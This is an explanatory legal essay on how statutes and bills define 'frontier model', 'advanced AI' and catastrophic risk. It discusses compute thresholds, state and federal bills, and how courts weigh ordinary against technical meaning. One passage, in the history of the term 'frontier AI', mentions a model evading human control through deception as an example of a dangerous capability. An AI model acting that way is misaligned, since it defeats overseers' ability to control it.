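# Defining existential risk and advanced AI in law

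## How a statutory definition works and how courts read it

Laws aimed at the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems apply to a small number of systems and are meant to prevent a small number of very large harms. Their definitions specify which ones. One definition identifies the systems, under a name such as "frontier model", "dual-use foundation model" or "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Many of these laws also define the harm, usually under the term "catastrophic risk" and occasionally "existential risk". Most of this vocabulary entered law only from 2023 onward. Engineers and philosophers had already used some of it in their own senses, and they still disagree about what makes a model dangerous and how to measure that danger. Legislatures have chosen wordings despite this disagreement, and companies, regulators and eventually judges have to work with them.

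### What a definition does in a statute

A statute of this kind typically has an operative provision that imposes a duty and a separate list of definitions. The operative provision might require every developer of a covered model to publish a safety plan, while the definitions fix what "developer" and "covered model" mean wherever the act uses them. Changing one figure in a definition can bring ten more companies under the duty, or release every company from it, without any change to the operative provision.

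A company needs the definition to find out whether it has any duties, ideally before it spends money on training a model. The agency that enforces the act needs it too, because the definition limits the agency's power. The agency cannot fine a developer whose model falls outside the definition, however worrying the model is. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when the definition is unclear, some companies comply out of caution with rules that do not apply to them, while others miss rules that do apply and are penalized. The public gets less protection, and there is more litigation over scope. Since the phrase "frontier model" has no self-evident meaning, the paper concludes that a law targeting such models without defining them would be unacceptably uncertain.

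A statutory definition is part of an act of a legislature, and only a new act can change it. A regulatory definition comes from an agency (or, less often, from an executive order), usually under power granted by a statute. Agencies can write and amend rules faster than a legislature can pass acts, opponents have fewer chances to block them, and agencies tend to have more specialists. But regulations are easier to challenge in court. Opponents can use grounds that do not exist against a statute, for instance that the agency exceeded its delegated power, and federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute as they once did. An agency can clarify a statutory definition or fill in what the legislature left open, but it cannot override the definition.

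Lawmakers often combine the two. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had the same layered structure, though it was not a statute. It began with a broad description of a "dual-use foundation model": a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order then directed the Department of Commerce to write and update the technical conditions for its reporting duties. Until then, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given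 its agency much less discretion. The agency could have reset the computing figures from 2027, but the bill itself fixed the rest of the definition, including a minimum training cost of $100 million, and only a new act could have changed it.

### From a risk to a number

These laws are meant to address risk, but nobody can measure a model's risk directly. Drafters instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk.

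Suppose a town has an old bridge that could collapse under heavy traffic. The town has no scale, so its ordinance bans every vehicle with more than three axles, using axles as a proxy for weight and weight as a proxy for danger. The ordinance is under-inclusive because it misses some vehicles the town meant to ban, such as an overloaded three-axle gravel truck. It is also over-inclusive, since it bans an empty four-axle flatbed that is light enough to cross safely. Lowering the limit to two axles would stop the gravel truck, but it would also ban every family car towing a small trailer.

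Frontier-AI law has the same structure. The danger may be that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The law uses the model's capability as a proxy for that danger, and training compute as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to be able to do more. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is used mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it with fair certainty afterwards, so both know early whether the law applies.

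A definition that relies on a proxy can drift from its purpose, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this happens particularly easily when one proxy is nested inside another. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A developer with an incentive to stay under a threshold will look for ways to do so. The other reason is technical progress. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes more under-inclusive every year.

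Adding a second test can help, and the definition's scope then depends heavily on whether "and" or "or" joins the two. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it crossed 10^26 operations *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model of that size in 2024. The "or" widened the definition to include strong models that might later be trained with less compute. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a newly trained model only if it crossed the compute line *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This narrowed the definition so that it would not cover ordinary models once 10^26 operations became cheap. At 2024 prices the cost floor excluded nothing, since no one could buy that much compute for less.

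### How judges read the words that remain

Every definition contains some words that are themselves undefined. Executive Order 14110, for example, did not define "broad data", "easily modified" or "serious risk". When a dispute depends on such a word, a court has to give it a meaning, and American courts start from ordinary meaning, the sense that a general reader gives the word. Basile (2024), in *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, distinguishes this presumption from the plain meaning rule, which lawyers often confuse with it. Courts use the presumption of ordinary meaning to choose a word's sense, and they depart from it when, as the Supreme Court put it in 2007, "context requires a different result". The plain meaning rule applies after that step. If the text is clear, the court must enforce it and may not let other considerations displace it.

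Courts give ordinary meaning so much weight today largely because judges have changed how they see their job. According to *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023), judges for generations typically asked what the legislators had understood, which public purpose the act served, and how it could reasonably apply to current circumstances. Textualists, whose approach Justice Antonin Scalia championed, ask what the words would have conveyed to an ordinary person when the act passed, and distrust evidence of what legislators privately intended. They now dominate the Supreme Court. *Progressive Textualism* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) cites a count showing that, between 2005 and 2017, the Court relied on text or plain meaning in almost half of its majority and plurality opinions on statutes.

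Textualists share a method but still reach different results. Eskridge and colleagues list at least twelve choices on which they regularly divide. The most important for AI law is whether a word has its ordinary or its technical meaning. In a passage quoted in *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024), Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner wrote that where a text deals with a scientific or technical subject, "a specialized meaning is to be expected". Basile (2026) describes an older textualism that also did not favor the lay reader, because it understood law as a largely technical language.

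The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about the federal computer-crime statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for the majority, treated "access" to a computer as a technical term, while Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, gave the word its ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, 2023). The terms "capability", "autonomy" and "model" could probably divide the Court in the same way.

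Once judges have chosen between the two senses, they can draw on several kinds of evidence. Dictionaries are the oldest, and the Supreme Court uses them increasingly often, but a word often has several entries in several dictionaries, so a judge can pick the definition that suits a preferred reading. *The Corpus and the Critics* (Lee and Mouritsen, 2021) defines a newer tool, corpus linguistics, as the study of language through large bodies of naturally occurring text. A judge using it searches millions of news articles or books to see which words tend to appear near the disputed one. Judges also still consider purpose. Even those who refuse to ask what legislators wanted will look at the rest of the act, and at the problem that gave rise to it, as context.

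A definition may also replace one contestable phrase with another. The Clean Water Act restricts pollution of "navigable waters" and defines that phrase as "waters of the United States". In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court still had to decide which waters those were. A majority limited them to streams, oceans, rivers and lakes, and included adjacent wetlands only where a continuous surface connection makes them indistinguishable from those bodies of water. Four justices, including Brett Kavanaugh, rejected that reading. An AI statute leaves courts with a similar problem if it defines a frontier model as one with "high-impact capabilities" but doesn't define those capabilities.

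### Bond v. United States: the label as a limit

A term's label may still matter after a statute defines it. If a legislature defines "frontier model" by a numerical threshold, changing the name could change how the law applies even if the threshold stays the same. The main reason to think so is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend was pregnant and that Bond's husband was the father. She stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, from Amazon. Over several months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals, both potentially lethal in high doses, on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Bond hoped to give her friend an uncomfortable rash. The friend's only injury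 was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, an offense punishable by imprisonment for any term of years. She pleaded guilty on condition that she could appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years.

The charge rested on a chain of definitions. Congress had passed the statute in 1998 to carry out an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it copied closely. A "chemical weapon" was a toxic chemical, unless the person intended it for a permitted purpose. A "toxic chemical" was any chemical that could kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by acting on their "life processes". The permitted purposes relevant to the case were peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine. Anyone applying these definitions would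 probably convict, because the powders were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The federal appeals court read the statute that way, but conceded that on the government's reading every kitchen cupboard in America might hold chemical weapons.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, began with the presumption that federal criminal law does not take over purely local crimes, which belong to the states, unless Congress clearly indicates that it should. Because that presumption resolves ambiguity, Roberts had to find the definition ambiguous, though it looked clear. He did so because its reach was improbably broad given the term it defined, reading it so broadly would have serious consequences, and a statute about chemical warfare and terrorism did not need such a broad reading.

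For drafters, the important step is the comparison of the definition with the term it defines. Roberts reasoned that educated English speakers would not call what Bond did an attack with a chemical weapon. In ordinary speech, that phrase means something very different from saying that she "used a chemical in a way that caused some harm". Two dictionaries tied "weapon" to combat, and nobody would describe smearing a door knob as combat. Roberts held that courts may consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term, particularly where it differs from the definition. He relied on a 2010 case in which the Court read "physical force" in the definition of "violent felony" to mean violent force, because the term being defined was "violent felony". He added that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing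 a chemical weapon.

Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond, but he voted for her on constitutional grounds. Marquette University Law School's account of the case quotes his objection that no earlier opinion had resolved a conflict between ordinary meaning and an unambiguous definition in favor of ordinary meaning. If that were the rule, he wrote, there would "hardly be any use in providing a definition". The objection is fair, because people who follow a definition to the letter want to know that courts will apply it as written. The majority partly conceded the point by calling the case unusual and resting the result on an "exceptional convergence of factors".

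Lay readers may be closer to Roberts than to Scalia here. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Tobia, Slocum and Nourse found through experiments that ordinary people bring an "intuitive anti-literalism" to rules. They did not test *Bond*, but a reader with that habit would resist a reading of the chemical weapons statute that covers poisoning goldfish.

Applied to AI, the reasoning in *Bond* could narrow a statutory definition but not widen it, since the label in that case only took conduct out of the definition. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Years from now, a developer whose mediocre model exceeds that threshold could argue that nobody would call it "frontier", but a regulator could not use the word to cover a very capable model below the threshold.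 Even the developer's argument looks weak. A number leaves less room for doubt than "toxic chemical" does, and much of *Bond* rested on a presumption that protects states against federal criminal law, which has no role when a court reads a state's own act. Terms for harm are more open to this kind of narrowing. If Congress attached criminal penalties to creating a "catastrophic risk" and defined the phrase loosely enough to cover an ordinary industrial accident, the gap between label and definition would look much like the one in *Bond*.

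### Testing ordinary meaning on ordinary people

Roberts appealed to what an educated speaker would say without citing any actual speakers. Judges usually treat ordinary meaning as a fact about how people understand words, so researchers can test it. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown, ran four experiments on whether dictionaries and corpus data lead their users to the meaning that people give a word.

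The first experiment used the most famous hypothetical in legal interpretation, a rule that reads "no vehicles in the park". It asked 206 people, recruited online, to decide whether each of ten things was a vehicle. One group simply answered questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" A second group saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle", with the word replaced by the made-up word "ailac" so that they could not rely on what they already knew. A third group saw corpus data for "ailac", which listed the words that most often appear near "vehicle" and gave some sample sentences from the news. Both of these groups then answered whether a car, and each of the other things, was an ailac. The dictionary group's answers were fairly close to the first group's. The corpus group left out far too much, and only half of them counted a bus.

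A second, smaller experiment suggested why. Tobia asked people to rate how far each thing was a *prototypical* vehicle and how far it was *technically* a vehicle, and kept the answers of the 82 who passed a comprehension check. The corpus verdicts correlated with the "prototypical" ratings (0.93), and the dictionary verdicts with the "technically" ratings (0.95). Newspapers mostly write about typical cases, while a dictionary entry has to cover unusual ones too.

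The third experiment involved 96 of the roughly 700 judges Tobia wrote to, 232 students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia law schools, and 201 laypeople. The list now had 25 items. Legal training made little difference, and all three groups split roughly evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle. All the judges who used their own sense of the word called a bus a vehicle, compared with 68% of those who had only the corpus data. Most judges working from the dictionary definition counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder as a vehicle, which hardly anyone does in ordinary speech. A fourth experiment, with 2,835 people, repeated the comparison for ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "tangible object", and found the same kind of divergence between the methods.

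Calculating an error rate from this requires deciding how many people must agree before a use counts as ordinary meaning. Tobia tried cutoffs of 50%, 75% and 90%. On average, people who relied on a dictionary definition or corpus data alone were wrong in 20 to 35% of cases. On the hardest items, 80 to 100% of them were wrong. They used one tool in isolation, with a nonsense word and no surrounding statute, which is not quite how any judge works. The error rates still give some reason to doubt an opinion that settles a close question with one dictionary entry.

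Tobia tested no term from AI law, so anything about "frontier" is inference. A dictionary will define the word as something like the outer edge of settled land or of existing knowledge, which is loose enough to cover any novel system, including a small model that leads one narrow field. News text probably ties "frontier model" to the flagship products of a few large companies, so a judge who relied on it might leave out an equally capable model built for chemistry. Tobia calls one version of this mistake the nonappearance fallacy. Some corpora contain no airplane described as a vehicle, yet most people, including judges, say that an airplane is one. Judges disagreed about whether a canoe is a vehicle, even though the word is familiar to everyone, so "frontier model" may have no settled public meaning for any tool to find.

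Scholars have drawn different lessons from the results. Tobia worked with Egbert and Thomas Lee, a leading advocate of the corpus method, on *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (2023), which proposes that judges sometimes combine the traditional tools with corpus data and surveys. In *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, Grove disputes both that ordinary meaning is mainly an empirical matter and that textualists themselves see it that way. In her view, a survey showing that most people read a statute differently from the Court does not by itself show that the Court was wrong.

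### When readers expect a technical meaning

All of this assumes that ordinary people want ordinary meanings. Textualists often defend their method by arguing that the public reads the law in everyday English, so courts should too. Tobia and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2023 article, using an idea from the philosophy of language called the division of linguistic labor. Most people can use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because they rely on others who can. Tobia and colleagues asked whether people rely on others in the same way for the meaning of words in a statute.

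*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* reports five studies with a total of 4,365 participants, according to its abstract. The first tested whether laypeople think legal experts know what legal terms mean, and whether they defer to the experts' interpretations. The second examined deference over technical meanings, and the third examined whether people can defer in this way and still be competent users of the word. The fourth directly tested the presumption of ordinary meaning. The fifth examined how people learn about the law.

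Readers considered whether a term appeared in a law or elsewhere, and whether it was an everyday or a legal term. They regularly took phrases in law to have technical legal meanings as well as ordinary ones. Courts do much the same, according to the article, which draws on more than 500 Supreme Court opinions that cite a legal dictionary. It reports that judges regularly consult such sources while saying they are looking for ordinary meaning.

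These studies did not test AI terms either, although researchers have separately asked lay readers what they think "existential risk" means. The closest evidence comes from a remark in *Progressive Textualism*, which cites findings that ordinary people expect technical terms to have technical meanings set by experts. Someone who reads "frontier model" in a statute will therefore probably assume that experts have given it a special meaning.

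It is less clear who that somebody is for "frontier model" than for "intent" or "tribunal", which courts have long used. "Frontier model" comes from AI companies and researchers, who use it for the most capable models of the moment, so the models it covers change with each major release. A statutory threshold of 10^26 operations stays the same. A small developer who relied on the experts' usage could therefore wrongly conclude that the law no longer covered last year's model. The statute gives fair notice only if that developer knows to look up the definition, and the five studies offer some reason to think that people do expect to need one.

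## "Advanced AI" and "frontier AI" as statutory terms

"Advanced" and "frontier" both rank an AI system against other systems, so either word can stop fitting an unchanged system once someone releases a better one. A term like "foundation model" doesn't have this problem, because it describes how a developer built the system. Drafters can avoid the problem by attaching a number or a date to the ranking word, and the state laws on frontier models attach a number. Where a statute uses the word alone, a court has to decide which systems to compare and as of what date.

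### "Advanced AI" among researchers and in Congress

People who work on AI policy use "advanced AI", which did not begin as a technical term, as an umbrella for whichever systems they expect to matter most. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, gathers 101 definitions of 69 such terms, from "strong AI" to "rogue AI". It lists two definitions for "advanced AI" itself. One covers systems substantially more capable and dangerous than existing ones, whether or not they are general, and the other covers "systems that are highly capable and general purpose". A protein-design model that far outdid its predecessors and could help someone design a pathogen would meet only the first definition, while a year-old chatbot would probably meet only the second.

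Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, an enacted law reproduced in the AI law database AGORA (2025), sets up a steering committee in the Department of Defense. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems" and study models "including frontier and world models". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not "advanced" or "frontier", so Congress has used both terms in law without settling what they mean.

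Section 6601 of the same act, also in AGORA, directs the National Security Agency to look for vulnerabilities in "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" and, two clauses later, to find ways to protect "artificial intelligence technologies". Courts usually assume that an added word makes a difference, so the advanced technologies should be a smaller class, but the section does not indicate how much smaller. The distinction has little practical effect, because both sections give tasks to officials and impose no duties on developers.

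The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on September 29, 2025, defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as an AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of these systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing program. No one could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day of introduction as the latest action.

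Because the definition relies on that number, the word "advanced" adds almost nothing, and the bill would operate in the same way if the term were "large artificial intelligence system". The definition covers a system that "was trained" above the threshold, while the definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to initiate a training run. A company on the first day of a run has not yet trained anything with 10^26 operations, so the first definition, read alone, would not cover the run. A court would probably read the two definitions together and include it, since the words about initiating a run would otherwise have no effect.

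The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a private draft by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), uses "advanced" to define "frontier" but leaves "advanced" undefined. The draft would require large developers to publish a safety and security framework. A developer qualifies as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months, counting only spending mainly attributable to "frontier AI research and development". The draft defines that phrase as work that is intended to develop "advanced artificial intelligence models" on extensive and diverse data, and that has the express or foreseeable aim of producing a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks and reasons about as well as a typical human, or better.

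The missing definition probably matters less than it seems to, because coverage depends mostly on the required aim. A video service that spent $1 billion on recommending films would not be covered, however advanced its models, because it was not trying to build a general reasoner. But the aim also determines which spending counts, so a company near the threshold would have a reason to argue that some of its projects never aimed at human-level reasoning, and its auditors would have to judge that claim.

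### Reading "advanced" without a number

Suppose a statute required every developer of "an advanced AI system" to publish a safety plan but didn't define the term. A court starting from ordinary meaning would find that "advanced" requires a comparison that the statute doesn't supply. Compared with older software, nearly anything that learns from data is advanced, including a spam filter and the face recognition in a phone camera.

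The noun "AI" doesn't narrow these terms much either. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel reviewed one hundred legal and policy definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third did not define AI at all. If the definition of AI includes calculators, adding "advanced" might exclude only the calculators. Advertising also broadens the term. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complains that "AI" has become a catch-all for everything from the simplest algorithms to the most complex systems, which it calls a marketing ploy. A company that had sold its product as "advanced AI" would find it awkward to deny in court that the product met that description.

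Legislative context could support a narrower reading. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a May 2025 background paper for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, described frontier models as "advanced AI that can perform a broad range of functions". It contrasted them with automated decision systems, which it called relatively simple tools for making predictions in specific contexts. A judge willing to use such material to interpret a California act would probably exclude the spam filter, but would still have to include every general-purpose chatbot, even old and weak ones that no legislator was worried about. Maas warns that courts may not read "advanced AI" or "frontier AI" as experts do, and the experts' own two definitions of "advanced" would not settle its meaning either.

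### Where "frontier AI" came from

"Frontier AI" has a shorter and clearer history than "advanced AI". In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.) proposed the term as the name for a class of models that governments should regulate. Its 24 contributors came from think tanks, universities, a law firm, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control through deception.

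Despite its name, this definition depends on how dangerous a model could be, and the model's rank matters only as evidence of that danger. The fifth-best model in the world would qualify if it could help a novice make a weapon. The definition uses the word "could" because many of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Since nobody could reliably predict that, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators begin with models that advance the state of the art. Some contributors preferred to use this criterion as the definition, with frontier development meaning work aimed at novel and broad capabilities. Regulators would then not have to judge a model's danger before they knew whether the law applied to it. All the contributors accepted that the published definition was too imprecise for regulation.

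Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its definition, which Maas includes in his collection, covers large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition made sense as a description of what the companies planned to build next, but read literally, it excludes every existing model. A law that copied it would therefore have stopped covering a model once it was released.

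The word "frontier" entered diplomacy in November 2023, when Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union used it for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. A model only had to match those capabilities, so the definition included existing models. The declaration also counted certain narrow AI systems with potentially harmful capabilities as frontier AI. It created no legal duties, so nobody had to say which models it covered.

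In American state law, the term "frontier" moved from the title of one bill to the operative provisions of later ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 was called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, but it placed its duties on developers of "covered models". That phrase has no ordinary meaning, so a court would have had no competing meaning to weigh against the bill's definition. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, instead defines "frontier model", and New York's RAISE Act uses the same term and threshold of 10^26 operations.

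A more recent federal bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, uses the word "frontier" without a numerical threshold or a ranking of models. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on June 2, 2026. It defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" as a general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model that the Secretary of Defense designates as having "significant national security relevance". The Secretary may base this designation on scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse, so an aging model could become a frontier model because the armed forces rely on it.

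Congress has let agencies add to statutory definitions before. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, point to the federal pesticide statute, under which a "pest" includes any organism that "the Administrator declares to be a pest". They also warn that if Congress does not expressly give an agency the power to define "frontier AI", courts may reject the agency's definition under the major questions doctrine. That doctrine requires clear congressional authorization before an agency can claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance, and in some settings a definition of "frontier AI" could plausibly be such a matter. An express power to designate, like the one in the Gillibrand bill, should be easier to defend.

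### A frontier that moves and a frontier fixed at a date

In everyday use, the models that count as "frontier" change over time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines them as the most advanced and capable "at a given time" and lists seven as of May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. "Frontier" here means roughly the best model of each leading company. A stricter reading would include only the one or two strongest models, because a frontier is an edge. If a statute left the word undefined, a court could defend either reading, and its choice would decide whether five of these companies had any duties.

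A worse consequence of the strict reading is that, over time, a model can leave the regulated class while being no less capable than before. Suppose the world's strongest model in 2026, model A, can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and a statute requires developers of frontier models to protect those models from theft and report serious incidents. Model B overtakes A in 2027, and model C overtakes both in 2028. If the frontier consists of the best two models, A has now left the class and its developer may drop the precautions.

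Maas describes this as a regulatory gap around harmful capabilities that are no longer at the frontier. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that models behind the frontier will presumably be available to more people and more kinds of people. The gap also affects models that looked harmless when their developers first tested them. Maas points out that someone may later reuse or combine such a model in a way that causes serious harm, when it may no longer be near the frontier.

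A moving frontier also makes planning hard for developers, because whether the law covers a company's model depends on what its rivals have built, some of which they keep secret. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to work out before training whether a planned model would be covered, which a pure ranking makes impossible. Under such a ranking, a developer can also help move an older model out of the covered class simply by releasing a stronger one.

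A statute can instead fix the frontier to a date or a named model. One definition in Maas's collection covers "models within one order of magnitude of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 similarly used 2024 as its fixed date. If the statute in the example had fixed the frontier at model A's level, it would continue to cover A, B and C, along with any small model that later matched A.

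Nothing ever leaves a class like that, so it keeps growing. In ten years a student might be able to train the equivalent of model A on rented computers, and a law written for a few companies would then apply to thousands of people. The law would be over-inclusive only if A's capabilities had become less dangerous by then, for example because better vaccines and stricter screening of DNA orders had made the virus easier to stop. Anderljung and colleagues give improved defenses as one reason why the category should change over time. If A's capabilities were still as dangerous as before, the law would be right to cover the student's model, though it would be hard to enforce.

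Some wordings leave it unclear whether the frontier is fixed or moves over time. "Today's most advanced models" could refer to the day the phrase was written or the day it is read, and "any existing" systems in the defense act has the same problem. Textualist judges ask what the words meant when the act passed, but that does not resolve the ambiguity, because a phrase can keep its meaning while the thing it refers to changes. "The tallest building in the city" means what it meant fifty years ago, but it probably now refers to a different building. Drafters can prevent the dispute by adding a few words, such as "as of January 1, 2026" or "at the time of training".

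Anderljung and colleagues discuss the further option of measuring a new model against the most capable models that have been shown to lack dangerous capabilities. A model expected to perform worse than one of those would be exempt. Van Arsdale and Frazier see a parallel in how the Food and Drug Administration handles generic drugs, which get a lighter review if the manufacturer can show that they are sufficiently similar to an approved drug. This frontier moves with new evidence of safety rather than with competitors' releases, so in the example, A would not drop out merely because B and C were stronger.

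The weakness of exempting models that are less capable than one known to be safe is that capability does not run along a single scale. A model may use less computing power and data than the safe model and still be more dangerous because its developer found a better algorithm. Regulators would have to tell trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies regard as highly sensitive. A safe model could also be better overall than another model while knowing much less about viruses, so clearing the first could wrongly exempt the second.

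Sexton also wants a statutory definition to be dynamic, but he means that officials should be able to adjust the threshold and, ideally, base it on capability. He does not suggest that last year's models should automatically fall outside the definition.

### Why drafters settled on "frontier"

"Frontier" probably caught on partly because "advanced" was too broad and "general-purpose AI" already had a legal meaning in Europe. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the European term because of that existing meaning, and described frontier systems as a narrower class within it. A narrow class was also politically useful because small companies and universities could see that the law was not about them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticizes many existing definitions as "unmoored from technical realities" but still wants frontier laws to stay focused on models whose capabilities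 create exceptional risks. It would leave discrimination and misuse of data to other laws, which regulate how people use a system.

The word "frontier" also has positive associations in Washington. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* mentions John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act, and links the word to discovery and innovation. But one person quoted in the post connected it with American expansion and colonialism.

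Critics also object that "frontier" is the industry's own word. Its origin makes it hard for the companies concerned to claim they didn't know the term referred to them. But if a statute leaves the word undefined and a court turns to expert usage, those companies could narrow the law's coverage by changing how they use the word. They employ many of the experts, and they decide which of their products to market as frontier models. A numerical definition removes most of that risk, which is a good reason to include one even if the number is crude.

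The more serious objection concerns narrow systems such as biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists design proteins or other biological parts. These tools can't hold a conversation or write software, so they are not foundation models in the usual sense, but Maas reports that many people think they may already help someone misuse biology. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models. They argued that the harm from a model optimized for toxicity or virulence is intended or at least foreseen, so targeted rules suit it better. They wrote that legislatures should urgently amend existing laws if those laws did not clearly cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models.

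One of their own examples complicates this argument. Researchers instructed a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. A law against intentionally creating dangerous models would apply to the person who redirected such a tool, but probably not to the developer who released it without safeguards.

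Drafters can address narrow systems without giving up the term "frontier AI". The Bletchley Declaration mentioned them separately, and Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold for biological models. The Gillibrand bill's "other large-scale model" could include a large enough biological tool. SB 53 does not cover such tools, because its frontier models must be foundation models. Maas notes that Seger and others would replace "frontier AI" with "highly capable foundation models". This would keep models from dropping out of the class as they age, but would still leave out biological tools.

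### "Model" or "system"

A statute can apply "advanced" or "frontier" to AI models or to AI systems, and the choice affects who has duties under the law. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how people define the two terms. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which define a model merely by its relation to a system. Most of the legal definitions go back to work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which made the boundary between models and systems less clear when it changed its wording.

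Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the design that determines how the parameters combine. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In a chatbot, the model is essentially a very large file of numbers and the design for using them. The hidden instructions, the filter that blocks certain requests and the window in which the user types are other parts of the system. A company that rents access to someone else's model and writes its own instructions has built a new system around an existing model.

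Three disputes show why the boundary between model and system matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had added brought out the behavior. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. It let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, which changed the system, although the personal data may have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mostly explain the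 split, so Clearview is the weakest of the three examples.

Frontier AI laws that regulate models base their coverage on the training run. This makes the responsible company fairly easy to identify, but the laws don't cover anything added to the model afterwards. Sexton gives the example of agentic systems, such as OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and the open-source OpenClaw, which let a model operate a computer by itself. These systems are not models, and some run on models well behind the frontier. In his view, rules written for models will not cover them, although they pose risks that the model alone does not.

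The Hawley-Blumenthal bill regulates AI systems and defines a system as "a particular model, program, or tool". Suppose a small company builds a scheduling assistant on top of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The assistant is a program, and one could say that it never "was trained", since only the underlying model went through training. On that reading, the company has no duties under the bill. But the bill would also let the Secretary demand an advanced system's model weights together with its "interface engine or other implementation", which suggests that a system includes the software around the model. On this second reading, the assistant could be part of an advanced system. The company could then face fines of $1 million a day, because the bill counts anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system as its developer.

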